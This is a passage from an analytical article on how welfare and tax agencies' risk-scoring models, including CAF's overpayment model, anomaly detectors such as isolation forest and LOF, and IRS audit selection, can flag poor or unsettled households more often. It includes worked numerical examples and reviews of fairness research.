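| 0 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1–13 | 25.9% | 16.2% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 14–50 | 36.3% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 51 or more | 36.4% | 9.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |

CAF did not publish the crude odds ratios, but they can be calculated from the percentages. The odds are 16.2 ÷ 83.8 = 0.193 in the group with a change 1 to 13 months earlier, and 11.5 ÷ 88.5 = 0.130 in the group with a change in the current month. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.9 and 0.8 for the two groups with older addresses.

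CAF's adjusted ratios all exceed 1, which makes it look as if every other group were riskier than people who have just moved. This comes from the choice of *reference group*, the group whose ratio analysts set to 1 and compare the others with. The reference group here holds 1.5% of files, compared with 68% for another variable that CAF's ethics committee discussed. The choice doesn't affect how the model ranks people, because only the differences between groups matter, but it makes the table hard to read.

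In the raw figures, files with a change of address 1 to 13 months earlier had twice the odds of a large overpayment as the long-settled group, but the model's address variable gave them a slightly lower score. Only files with a change 14 to 50 months earlier received a higher score from that variable than the long-settled group did.

Such a small reference group also makes the published ratios imprecise. According to La Quadrature du Net, the survey behind the model covers 10,500 randomly chosen files a year. If CAF used two full years, the group had about 315 files, of which 36 met the target. With so few cases, the group's true odds could easily be a third higher or lower, which would change all three published ratios. The comparison between the large groups is more reliable.

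The table has errors too. It lists 788.0% of households with a recent birth grant as meeting the target, probably because someone typed 7.88 into a spreadsheet cell that displays numbers as percentages. Weighting each group's rate by its share of files should give the same overall rate for every variable, but it gives 10.8% for undelivered mail, 11.4% for address changes and 13.0% for file events. These gaps are too large to come from rounding. An error of this kind would not erase the contrast between 16.2% and 9.0%, but small differences in the table deserve little trust.

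### Why the pattern changes after adjustment

Crude and adjusted ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1 if the groups differ on the model's other variables. As a simplified example, suppose that files are either simple or complicated, and that 44% of people who have just moved have complicated files, compared with 14% of those who moved 14 to 50 months ago.

| | Just moved | Moved 14–50 months ago |
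|---|---|---|
| Simple files that meet the target | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Complicated files that meet the target | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Share of files that are complicated | 44% | 14% |
| All files that meet the target | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Within each type of file, the odds are 1.6 times as high for the older moves. But overall, people who have just moved have the higher rate, because many more of their files are complicated. The bottom row matches CAF's real percentages and the 1.6 matches its adjusted ratio, but the other figures are invented.

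Something similar probably happened in the real data. Recent movers and new claimants are more likely to be on the minimum-income benefit or to have an unstable income. The model already raises their scores for those reasons, so it gives the address little or no extra weight. Long-settled files include more of the steady households that rarely have large overpayments. This fits the shared-cause route, in which hardship accounts for most of the raw link between moves and overpayments.

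A move may still cause overpayments directly. Some variables the model holds fixed, such as undelivered mail and suspensions, can result from a move, so adjusting for them removes part of any harm the move did from the estimate. Timing could also matter, because a move this month cannot yet have caused an overpayment lasting six months, but a move 18 months ago could have. If some moves caused errors that went unnoticed, one would expect the rise from 1 to 1.2 to 1.6. The fall to 1.3 would also fit, since most errors from very old moves should have ended.

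An adjusted ratio of 1.2 is therefore the weight left for the change of address after the model adjusts for 40 other variables, not the effect of moving house. The move may itself have changed some of those variables.

### Mail, housing and neighbourhood

Returned mail has a clearer link to overpayments. Among files with no returned letters in the past year, 10.6% met the target, compared with 18.1% of those with one and 22.2% of those with two or more. The crude odds ratios are about 1.9 and 2.4. After adjustment they are 1.4 and 1.8, so much of the link remains. Returned mail is closer than the address date to the problem Terryberry describes, because it can reveal an unreported move. Only 2% of files had any. It may also pick up people in hostels or shared homes whose post gets lost.

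Housing type has unexpected effects on the score. People who live somewhere free of charge, often with relatives or friends, had the highest raw rate of any housing type, with 18.2% of files meeting the target. But their adjusted odds ratio is 0.8, compared with 1 for tenants in ordinary unfurnished lets, whose raw rate was 16.2%. The months the woman spent with her sister would therefore lower her score slightly, other things being equal. Homes let under an agreement with the state, most of them social housing, have a ratio of 0.7. Collective accommodation and hostels have the lowest ratio, 0.4, and only 2.9% of those files met the target.

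The model also scores people by where they live. In areas where at most a quarter of claimants had low incomes, 5.1% of files met the target. The rate was 10.8% where the share was between a quarter and a half, and 13.2% where it was higher. The adjusted ratios for the three groups are 1, 1.4 and 1.2. Someone who moves from a prosperous town to a poorer one can therefore get a higher score because more claimants there have low incomes, even if her own income and household stay the same.

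These weights multiply, so a move with ordinary complications can raise a score considerably. Suppose that in January the woman had lived in her flat for five years and had a score of 0.50. By September she has moved to a flat in a poorer area, and has had one returned letter and one suspension while CAF waited for a document.

| Entry | January | September | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since address change | 51 or more | 1 | × 0.92 |
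| Returned letters in the past year | 0 | 1 | × 1.4 |
| Suspensions in the past 18 months | 0 | 1 | × 1.2 |
| Low-income share of local claimants | 25% or less | 25–50% | × 1.4 |
| All four together | | | × 2.17 |

If nothing else in her file changed, her score would rise from 0.50 to 0.68. The address variable alone would have reduced it to 0.48.

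## How anomaly detection turns rare circumstances into high scores

The French weights came from files in which CAF had already established which claimants had overpayments. Strict anomaly detection instead scores each claim only by how unusual it is, so checks that find nothing wrong do not lower the score.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest is a popular method that Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in *Isolation Forest* (2008). It relies on the idea that anomalies are "few and different", as the same researchers put it in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, and are therefore easy to separate from everything else. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a variant, sets out the procedure:

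1. The program draws a random sample of claims, for example 256.
2. It picks a variable at random, such as the number of moves in two years.
3. It picks a random cut between the lowest and highest values in the sample, and divides the claims into those below the cut and those above it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 within each part until every claim is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
5. It counts the cuts that each claim went through, which is the claim's *path length*.
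6. It builds many such trees from different samples and averages the path lengths.

Suppose one claimant in the sample has moved six times and nobody else has moved more than twice. If the program picks number of moves as the first variable, a random cut between 0 and 6 has a two-in-three chance of falling above 2 and isolating her immediately. A claimant with one move and an average rent has many similar neighbours, so it takes far more cuts to isolate him.

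The program then converts the average path length to a score. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives the formula:

score = 2^(−average path length ÷ c), where c = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.577) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the sample size, and c adjusts for larger samples needing more cuts. For 256 claims, c is about 10.2. A claim that takes 10.2 cuts on average gets a score of 0.5, and one that takes only five gets 0.71. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and scores well below 0.5 indicate an ordinary case.

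Even if every claim in the caseload were correct, some would still score 0.71 because they would be easier to separate from the rest. The direction of the difference doesn't matter either, so a very high rent or nine children can isolate a claim as quickly as six moves can. Whether the method gives high scores mainly to poor people therefore depends on which variables the designers include. Counts of moves, returned letters and suspensions give people with disrupted lives several ways to be unusual.

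### Local density and reconstruction error

Another common method, the *local outlier factor* (LOF), compares each claim only with the claims most like it. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) explains the calculation. The program needs a measure of distance between claims, so someone has to decide how many euros of rent count as much as one move. It then finds each claim's nearest neighbours, perhaps the closest five, and calculates the claim's density, which is 1 divided by its average distance to them. (The full method also adjusts very short distances to keep the densities stable.) The score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the claim's own density.

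If a claimant's average distance to her neighbours is 4, her density is 0.25. If each neighbour's average distance to their own neighbours is 1, each neighbour's density is 1 and the claimant's score is 4. A score near 1 means a claimant is about as closely surrounded as her neighbours are.

LOF and isolation forest can score the same claims very differently, so whether a family looks suspicious can depend on which of these standard methods an analyst chose. For example, a city might have moved 50 families in a caseload of 10,000 between hostels, so that all of them have four recent addresses and similar benefits. Each family has close neighbours among the other 49, so LOF gives them all scores near 1, which count as normal. But a random sample of 256 claims would contain only one or two of these families, so isolation forest would separate them quickly and give them high scores.

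An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses each claim into a few numbers and then rebuilds the claim from them. Designers train it on the whole caseload to make the rebuilt claims match the originals. It learns to rebuild common patterns well but still rebuilds rare ones poorly. The size of the mismatch between a claim and its rebuilt version, called the *reconstruction error*, is the claim's anomaly score.

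Deepak P and Abraham quote a classic definition by the statistician D. M. Hawkins, in which an outlier is an observation that differs so much from the others that it arouses suspicion that a different process produced it. An eviction is a different process from an ordinary move, so a detector that flags an evicted family may have worked as intended. The agency errs when it assumes that the different process was fraud.

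### Rare overall, common among the poor

Suppose an agency has records on 10,000 households, a fifth of them deprived. Over two years, 10% of the deprived households and 1% of the others moved three or more times. The agency flags all of these frequent movers. Suppose also that 2% of households in each group commit fraud, and that frequent movers are no more likely to commit it than other households.

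| | Deprived | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Frequent movers, all flagged | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Fraudulent households among them | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Honest households among them | 196 | 78.4 | 274.4 |

The agency has flagged 2.8% of households, and 71% of those are deprived. An honest deprived household was ten times as likely to be flagged as an honest household that was not deprived. The agency can expect to find five or six frauds among the 280 flagged households, the same number as if it had picked 280 at random.

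If frequent movers were twice as likely to commit fraud, the 280 flags would include about 11 frauds, more than chance would produce. The other 269 or so households would still be honest, and most of them deprived.

The tenfold gap is invented, and it is much wider than the gap in the figures for French claimants, where about 13% of those on low incomes and 9% of the others moved in a year. But those figures count everyone who moved at least once, and a modest gap in averages can become a large one among extreme cases. Suppose deprived households average 0.8 moves in two years, others average 0.4, and moves happen independently of each other. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, 4.7% of deprived households and 0.8% of the others would move three or more times. Deprived households would be flagged six times as often, although they move only twice as often on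 average. If one forced move tends to lead to another, as in Milwaukee, the gap should be wider still.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tests this effect on US census data, using a screening rule that flags people who match at least a set number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and Black women 1.49, a ratio of about 2.5. With a threshold of three matches, the rule flagged 69.6% of the men and 16.9% of the women, a ratio of about four. With a threshold of six, the ratio was 30. The paper also gives a ratio of 107 for seven matches, but its percentages and group sizes imply that this figure rests on a single woman out of 1,399. The general pattern is convincing without it. Black women had the fewest false alerts here, so whether this kind of screening falls on disadvantaged groups depends on which attributes the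 designers count.

A benefit agency with few investigators has to set a high threshold, so it investigates only the highest-scoring cases, where group differences are largest.

### Why some groups stand out

Poverty is common in a benefit caseload. A single person who has lived on the same benefit at the same address for years may be the most typical claimant, and a detector would give her a low score. It would probably give high scores to people whose poverty is irregular, with short jobs, borrowed rooms and changing households.

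A simulation in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) supports this. It started with two groups of 1,000 artificial people, with the same share of truly risky cases in each, and then removed people from one group at random. As that group shrank, isolation forest flagged more of it, and a larger share of those flags were wrong. An autoencoder did the same to a lesser degree. LOF instead put more false flags on the larger group.

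The researchers also prove that isolation forest tends to split a more spread-out group sooner even when both groups are the same size. For welfare, this matters more than the effect of group size. People in unstable circumstances could make up half the caseload and still be flagged more often, because their files differ more from one another. Analysts could not fix this by collecting better data, since the files might already describe people's lives accurately.

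### What fair detectors make equal

Several researchers have tried to correct such differences, usually for groups defined by sex, race or age. In 2020, Davidson and Ravi proposed a check that leaves the detector and its scores unchanged, so it does not make detection worse. As Deepak P and Abraham describe it, the check looks for explanations based on sensitive attributes that distinguish the flagged cases from the rest, and a person with knowledge of the field judges whether they reveal unfairness. In the example above, it could identify deprivation as an explanation, but only if somebody had recorded who was deprived.

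The simplest correction is a quota, under which the agency could flag the most unusual 2.8% of each group, or 56 deprived households and 224 others. The agency would catch less fraud if frequent moving is a real sign of it, because the quota replaces households that moved three times with others that moved twice, but it would lose nothing if moving is unrelated to fraud. Deepak P and Abraham accept quotas for a single characteristic but consider them impractical for several at once, since nationality and ethnicity alone could produce 2,000 combinations.

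Their own method, FairLOF, adjusts the distances in LOF. If the standard version flags too many people from small groups, FairLOF shortens the distances between people from different groups, so that someone surrounded by members of another group looks less isolated. They tested it on four datasets. The largest contained census records of 48,842 people. For this dataset, they wanted the 500 flagged people to resemble the whole dataset in marital status, race, sex and nationality. Their results imply that replacing 28 of the 500 reduced the mismatch by 34%, and replacing 56 reduced it by 40%. On the smallest dataset, 649 student records, the mismatch fell by at most 17%.

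The datasets had no labels for true outliers, so the researchers could measure only how far FairLOF's list differed from LOF's. They could not tell whether the 28 replacements made the list better or worse at identifying true outliers.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) had labels. In *FairOD*, they trained an autoencoder with two extra penalties. The first penalizes correlation between scores and group membership, which pushes the groups' flag rates together. The second penalizes departures from the original detector's ranking within each group. Without it, a detector could equalize flag rates by choosing people at random.

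Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD, a detector with a fairness penalty, on four real datasets and two artificial ones. The ordinary autoencoder flagged groups at very unequal rates even though it did not have the group variable. On a scale where 1 means equal rates, FairOD came close to 1 on average, nine times the ordinary detector's value. It ranked true outliers about as accurately as the ordinary detector. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed false flags on minorities, which would explain why accuracy stayed about the same.

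None of those datasets contains benefit fraud. The outliers in the real datasets are high earners, people who defaulted on credit, abusive tweets and advertisements. To train FairOD, an agency would also need to know which claimants were deprived, and benefit files may not record that. Because the second penalty preserves the original order within each group, the poor households flagged for checks would still tend to be those that had moved most often, even if the poor as a group were treated equally.

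Zhang and Davidson's fair deep detector, also from 2020, tries to remove all group information. One neural network learns a compact description of normal cases, and a second is trained to predict each person's group from that description. The designers adjust the first network until the second can no longer predict the group. This method also aims for equal flag rates. Its main drawback, which Shekhar and colleagues and later researchers raise, is that such paired training is unstable. When Shekhar and colleagues tested a similar method of their own, its flag rates were much less equal than FairOD's.

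Xiao, Tang and Fan (2025) prove in *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* that, without labelled anomalies or further assumptions, a useful detector can guarantee only equal false positive rates, meaning that normal cases in each group have the same chance of being flagged. It can't guarantee equal overall flag rates or an equal chance of catching the true anomalies in each group. Equal false positive rates matter most to honest claimants, and the 10% and 1% in the example violate that equality.

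One detector converts each group's normal cases to the same simple distribution, so that one threshold treats the groups alike. Its designers report that it balances accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods. But they assume that all the training data are normal. A benefit agency's files contain undiscovered overpayments, so the agency would first have to check a set of claims to meet that condition.

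Leaving sensitive attributes out of the data does not always remove their influence. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) reports that age and income emerged as main dimensions in an unsupervised map of survey and census data, although the researchers had excluded both. Averages over broad groups can also hide unfairness to smaller ones. In tests on face images, *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) found deep detectors fair to most groups but unfair to some subgroups. A detector could similarly flag deprived and other households at equal rates while flagging nearly everyone in hostels.

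### Unusual circumstances in deployed tools

In public descriptions of welfare software, unusualness is usually one factor among several and rarely the only one. Pondera, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2020, sells American agencies FraudCaster, a product that scores benefit applicants and recipients. According to EPIC, a US privacy group that obtained contracts and design documents from several states, FraudCaster's flags for food stamp fraud include "excessive" address changes, shopping trips of 25 miles or more, and two or more households using the same internet address.

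"Excessive" only means something relative to a norm. When staff choose the limit by hand, the flag is a rule. It measures rarity only if they base the limit on what other recipients do. FraudCaster also adjusts its scores using the outcomes of past investigations, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector.

One event can set off all three flags. Suppose a family loses its home and moves in with cousins 30 miles away who also receive food stamps. The family has a new address, perhaps its third in a year. The two households share an internet connection, and the mother still shops near her old home because she works there. An investigator might treat the flags as separate evidence, although they have a single innocent cause.

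Each flag could also indicate a real problem. Someone might use one computer to apply for several fictitious households, and a long trip to one shop might mean a recipient is selling benefits there. Error rates would help show how often the flags are right, but EPIC says Pondera publishes none. EPIC also quotes the company's chief executive as believing that 75% of applications to federal programmes in some states were "very likely fraud", which would make false positives seem a minor problem.

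Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, has looked for unusual households more directly. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes a model called Really Single, which predicts whether people who claim as single actually have a partner. One of its inputs is an "unusual" living pattern or family arrangement. Amnesty objects that this could pick out couples who live apart because of a disability, or three-generation homes, which are common among migrants. Another model prioritises people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for fraud investigation.

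The agency told Amnesty that its use of citizenship did not count as processing sensitive personal information. That reply addresses data protection law, but not whether people with foreign ties are overpaid more often, which an investigator would need to know. Foreign ties can be relevant because moving abroad may end an entitlement, but travel or residence records would be more direct evidence of a move than citizenship.

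The UK's *risk-based verification*, which critics often discuss alongside anomaly detectors, scores how closely an application resembles past fraudulent ones, so it depends on old cases rather than rarity. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* reports that one in three local councils once used it for housing benefit and council tax support. A low score might mean that copies of documents are enough, while a high one can lead to phone calls, a home visit or demands for original documents.

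The campaign group, which opposes these tools, also obtained profiles that complicate the link between poverty and high scores. Low scores were typical of single men under 25 with no job and little capital. High scores were typical of couples aged 35 to 54, many of whom were not working or worked part-time with some other income. Both profiles include people without jobs, so being out of work cannot by itself explain a high score.

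### When rarity exposes organised fraud

The best argument for anomaly detection is that it can find fraud nobody has seen before. A supervised model learns from cases that investigators have already caught, so a gang with a new method may get a low score. An anomaly detector needs no earlier example. Suppose a gang files 40 false claims and has the money paid into three bank accounts. Nearly all honest claimants have their own account or share one with a partner, so a variable that counts claims per account would make the gang's claims stand out.

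Ding and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of when this works. They compared *clustered* outliers, which resemble one another as a gang's claims might, with *scattered* ones, which are unusual in different ways. They also made one group's data more variable, as the files of people with unstable lives might be. All four detectors they tested stayed accurate and treated the groups fairly evenly when the outliers were clustered, but when they were scattered, accuracy fell and the more variable group received more false flags.

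This supports using anomaly detection against organised fraud but not against individual claimants who each hide something different. Even the good result came under favourable conditions. The average clustered outlier was ten standard deviations from the average honest case on each relevant variable, so the two groups hardly overlapped. The researchers also chose each detector's settings by checking them against the true answers, which an agency looking for an unknown kind of fraud does not have.

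LOF can miss a gang because the gang's claims are close neighbours of one another, the same reason it gives the 50 hostel families normal scores. Isolation forest can separate the gang's claims with a few cuts, but it may also separate the hostel families.

The variable therefore has to be one that honest people rarely trigger. Thirteen claims paid into one bank account have few innocent explanations, and staff can quickly rule out the obvious one, a charity that manages money for its residents. But people move three times in two years for many innocent reasons. A gang that invents claimants can also choose their housing history, and would be safest giving each of them one long-standing address.

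## How the choice of what to predict makes hardship look like fraud

To train a supervised model to predict fraud, an agency has to know which past overpayments were deliberate, and it seldom does. A file can show that a claimant declared €400 less than she earned, but not whether she lied, forgot a shift or misread the form. CAF therefore trains its model on all overpayments, whatever their cause, and Rotterdam's training label also mixed deliberate and unintended cases. Such a model may predict overpayments well, but people misinterpret its scores when they treat a high one as a sign of fraud.

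### Equal fraud, unequal error

Suppose an agency has 5,000 claimants with settled lives and 5,000 whose homes, jobs and households change often. Both groups commit fraud at the same rate, but the unsettled group has more changes to report and makes four times as many honest mistakes.

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 (1%) | 50 (1%) |
| Honest error | 250 (5%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| All overpayments | 300 (6%) | 1,050 (21%) |
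| Fraud as a share of overpayments | 17% | 5% |

A model trained on all overpayments learns a rate of 21% for the unsettled group and 6% for the other, so it scores the unsettled group 3.5 times as high. If recent moves separate the two groups in the data, moving house gets an odds ratio of about 4.2, although movers commit no more fraud than anyone else.

If the agency checks 1,000 claimants from the unsettled group, it will find about 210 overpayments, compared with 135 if it picks claimants at random. It will find ten frauds either way. Among overpaid claimants, those with higher scores are therefore less likely to have cheated than those with lower scores.

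The model would produce the same scores if the unsettled group had 3% fraud and 18% honest error, so a high overpayment rate can't show whether a group commits more fraud than others.

### What CAF's target includes

The €600 threshold in CAF's target is a total over at least six months, which CAF describes as an average of about €100 a month. Lighthouse Reports, citing a CAF training manual, gives it as €600 a month, which would make the smallest qualifying debt €3,600. The six-month minimum is meant to avoid checks on errors that would have corrected themselves.

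According to Lighthouse Reports, the manual justifies the target as "neither too rare nor too frequent" and as covering 98% of fraudulent payments. The first reason is sound, because a model needs plenty of examples, and at a rate of 18% the 12,000 random files behind the 2026 model contain about 2,160. The second reason is easy to misread, because most of the cases inside the target can be honest mistakes even if it covers nearly all fraud.

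The outcomes suggest that they are. Staff classed 7% of the model-led checks in 2024 as fraud. If 35% of those checks led to a repayment, as in the years from 2019, staff classed only about one repayment in five as fraud.

CAF attributes 26% of the fraud cases it detected in 2024 to model-led checks, which made up only about 6% of the checks its staff carried out. This may be partly because model-led checks were more thorough. Between a quarter and a third of them were home visits (CAF's figures disagree slightly), compared with less than 4% of all staff checks, and investigators on home visits have special powers. A better test would compare the 7% with the fraud rate in the random samples, but CAF's presentation of the model does not give that rate.

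The €600 threshold also ties the target to poverty, whether or not households are honest. A household that receives €90 a month cannot be overpaid by €600 in six months, whatever it conceals, while one that receives €900 a month can reach that sum through a modest mistake about its income. CAF acknowledges that larger benefits mechanically raise the chance of meeting the target. It also accepts that its model selects more low-income households than better-off ones, but considers this unavoidable because the benefits most prone to overpayment depend on income.

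### Why CAF does not target underpayments

CAF could have trained its model to find any large error, including money it owes to claimants. It chose overpayments because they are more common and stay uncorrected for longer. It estimates from random samples that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. If most underpayments are corrected anyway, checking for them is less useful.

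The main objection is that the sums owed to claimants are large, but those sums are weak evidence about the model. CAF's checks in 2024 led to corrections worth €1.68 billion, a quarter of which, about €420 million, went to claimants. However, 92% of those checks were automatic corrections based on data from other public bodies. The relevant figure for the model is the 17% of checks that ended with CAF owing the household.

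CAF's two-year comparison also leaves out the harm caused by delays. An underpayment corrected after 20 months counts the same as one corrected after a month, but a family without savings may have fallen behind on rent during the longer wait.

Predicting underpayments as well as overpayments would probably not spare poor households many checks, because people with irregular incomes can make mistakes in either direction. But it would make a high score harder to treat as an accusation, since someone with a high score might be owed money.

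### Probability or amount in tax audits

Tax agencies face a similar choice. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) measured its effects using 71,900 random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from 2010 to 2014. They trained some models to predict the probability that a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and others to predict the amount understated. Each model selected the top 0.644% of taxpayers, matching the average audit rate in those years.

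| Model | What it predicts | Audits finding no significant error | Tax found | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Probability | 12.8% | $6.1 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Probability | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount | 23.3% | $10.2 billion | $0.50 billion |

A random forest averages the results of many decision trees. When it predicted the probability of understatement, its selections were almost all correct, but it found only half as much money as the simpler model and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. The random audits showed that understatement became more common as income rose, but the forest left out high earners because their errors were harder to predict.

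Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing another $500 and a second has a 40% chance of owing another $20,000. A model that predicts the probability of owing more tax ranks the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts the expected amount ranks the second higher, at $8,000 against $475. When Black and colleagues switched the target to the amount, audits moved towards high earners and the tax found more than tripled.

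Switching from predicting probability to predicting the amount spreads audits more fairly across incomes, but it also leads to audits of many more people who had no significant error. With about 1.1 million audits a year, using the forest that predicted probability would have meant auditing roughly 39,000 such people, compared with roughly 262,000 for the forest that predicted the amount.

The researchers also tried keeping the target and correcting the selection afterwards. A rule that audit rates must not fall as income rises reduced revenue by only about $50 million, but it did not bring the gains of predicting the amount. Training the model to catch understatement at equal rates across income groups cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion.

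A fixed budget can undo the benefit of predicting the amount instead of the probability. Audits in the richest tenth of taxpayers cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by post. With $125 million to spend, which the researchers estimate is roughly the agency's actual budget, audits chosen by the forest that predicted the amount found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the forest that predicted probability. Choosing taxpayers by expected return per dollar spent raised the total to about $20 billion, but selected almost only people on low incomes, whichever model supplied the predictions.

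### Which unpaid tax counts

An agency also has to decide which kinds of error to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits, estimating race from names and neighbourhoods because the IRS does not record it. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

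Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners claimed on US tax returns. According to public documents, the main system for selecting these claimants for audit looks for wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used data from random audits to simulate the IRS doing the same number of audits but looking for all underreported tax instead.

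| How the IRS ranks credit claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on true amounts are benchmarks, because no agency knows the result of an audit in advance. Changing the kind of error reverses the racial gap with both the predicted and the true amounts.

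The reversal arises because the groups tend to make different mistakes. Auditors found a wrongly claimed child or other dependant on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family circumstances and the rules contribute to this gap, since an unmarried partner often cannot claim a child they help to support. The people who owed the most had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. A search for overclaimed credits ranks them low because most of what they owe is ordinary tax.

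This resembles the invented example, because a group whose lives fit the rules badly makes more of the errors the agency chose to look for. The tax study also does not separate deliberate errors from honest ones, so it cannot show which group cheats more.

Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap among credit claimants depended on whether the model counted only overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax. They found no evidence that predicting a probability rather than an amount explained the gap. Prediction errors also contributed. The gap was about 60% wider with predicted credit overclaims than with true ones, possibly because data such as birth records were less complete for Black families.

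The broader target would have found more money per audit, an average of $10,164 instead of $5,952, but the audits would have cost far more. The IRS spent about $370 to audit a credit claimant with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the share of audits involving such income would have risen from 3% to 93%.

### When an unanswered letter counts as an error

Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS can close them without hearing from the taxpayer. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by the main credit system from 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer did not respond. In such cases, if the IRS has not yet paid the refund, it withholds the money and records the audit as having found an error.

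GAO notes that frequent moves make it harder for people on low incomes to receive and answer letters. A family that loses its home could therefore miss an audit letter, lose its tax credit and be recorded as non-compliant. The IRS uses past results to plan its audits, so trying to reduce the number that find nothing could lead it to audit more people who do not reply.

IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many non-responders were entitled to the credit. They also estimated that counting non-response overstated error about as much for Black taxpayers as for others. Those findings weaken the claim that non-response creates the racial gap, but officials acknowledged that some people who do not reply are probably eligible.

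### What the tax agency has changed

The IRS has considered the change of target that the research supports. Its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate in a letter that the agency was evaluating "optimizing on broader tax issues" instead of focusing on overclaims of the credit (quoted in L.A. Focus' *Report Finds Blacks Audited Three to Five Times More Than Non-Black Taxpayers*). In September 2023, Werfel (2023) told Congress that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail of several credits. It had also changed how its risk scoring used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

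The IRS cut these audits in fiscal year 2024, but according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, it did not yet have results from its efforts to reduce the racial gap. GAO reports that the IRS began using a new scoring model that year. In the model's pilot, the IRS measured how much money audits recovered as well as the share that found an error. The model selected largely different returns from the old one, but many of the audits still ended without an adequate reply from the taxpayer.

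In a September 2024 letter, an advisory subcommittee called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would reduce the gap (Treasury Department, 2024). GAO lists all six of its recommendations as open, although its last recorded IRS updates are from January 2025.

Since then, the agency has lost much of the capacity that a broader target would need. It shed tens of thousands of employees in 2025 and opened over 120,000 fewer audits than the year before, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that the extra tax proposed after in-person field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the extra tax proposed after postal audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025. These amounts do not show whom the IRS audited, but they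 suggest a shift away from the field audits that complex business income often requires.

### Would a different target help claimants?

Predicting the size of overpayments would probably not help poor claimants. High earners can owe the most unpaid tax, but the largest welfare payments tend to go to households with little income and several children. Those households can therefore also receive the largest overpayments. CAF says households with no income would face more checks if it selected the files with the highest benefits. Ranking files by expected overpayment could have a similar effect.

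Training a model only on confirmed fraud would match its target to what is suspected, but a random sample contains few such cases. If 2% of CAF's 12,000 files were fraudulent, the model would have 240 examples instead of 2,160. Its labels would also depend on investigators' judgements of intent. If investigators wrongly classed one honest error in ten as fraud, recorded fraud in the invented example would be 1.5% in the settled group and 3% in the unsettled one, so the model would learn that unsettled people commit fraud twice as often.

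A more practical change would be to remove errors that the agency caused or could have spotted in its own records from what the model is trained to predict. Auditors can often identify these errors from the file without guessing at anyone's motives. The change would stop the model from raising people's scores because of clerical errors, though it would not separate a claimant's honest mistake from a lie.

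The agency could also keep the target and change how it responds to a high score. An overpayment score is a reasonable guide to who might need help with a declaration. Among 1,000 unsettled claimants in the example, 200 have an honest error that a phone call might resolve, and ten are committing fraud. An unnecessary offer of help also does much less harm than an unnecessary investigation. But the call could warn the ten, so the agency would still need some checks.

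CAF plans to use its 2026 model both to select files for checks and to guide its work on preventing overpayments. Its data give some reason to expect that helping people with their declarations prevents overpayments. Only 6% of files managed by a professional guardian had the outcome the model predicts, compared with 18% of other files, and most of the difference remained after adjustment. CAF attributes this to the guardian's help with declarations, though people with guardians may also have steadier circumstances that the model does not capture.

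Removing the need for a declaration could prevent more errors than advice does. Since March 2025, CAF has used data from employers and public bodies to fill in income declarations across France for the minimum-income benefit and the in-work benefit. The IRS has taken a smaller step by developing alerts that let taxpayers correct possible mistakes before an audit.

Pre-filled forms have also given CAF a new warning sign. The 2026 model multiplies a claimant's odds of a large overpayment by 2.9 if she lowers the pre-filled income by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations and the specialist unit has not checked her corrections. CAF estimated this weight from 2022 and 2023 files, before pre-filling began, apparently by comparing claimants' declarations with employers' reports. The model gives the same weight to someone who corrects her employer's mistake today as to someone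 who left income off a blank form in 2022, though the two may have little in common.

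## How past investigations shape what the model learns

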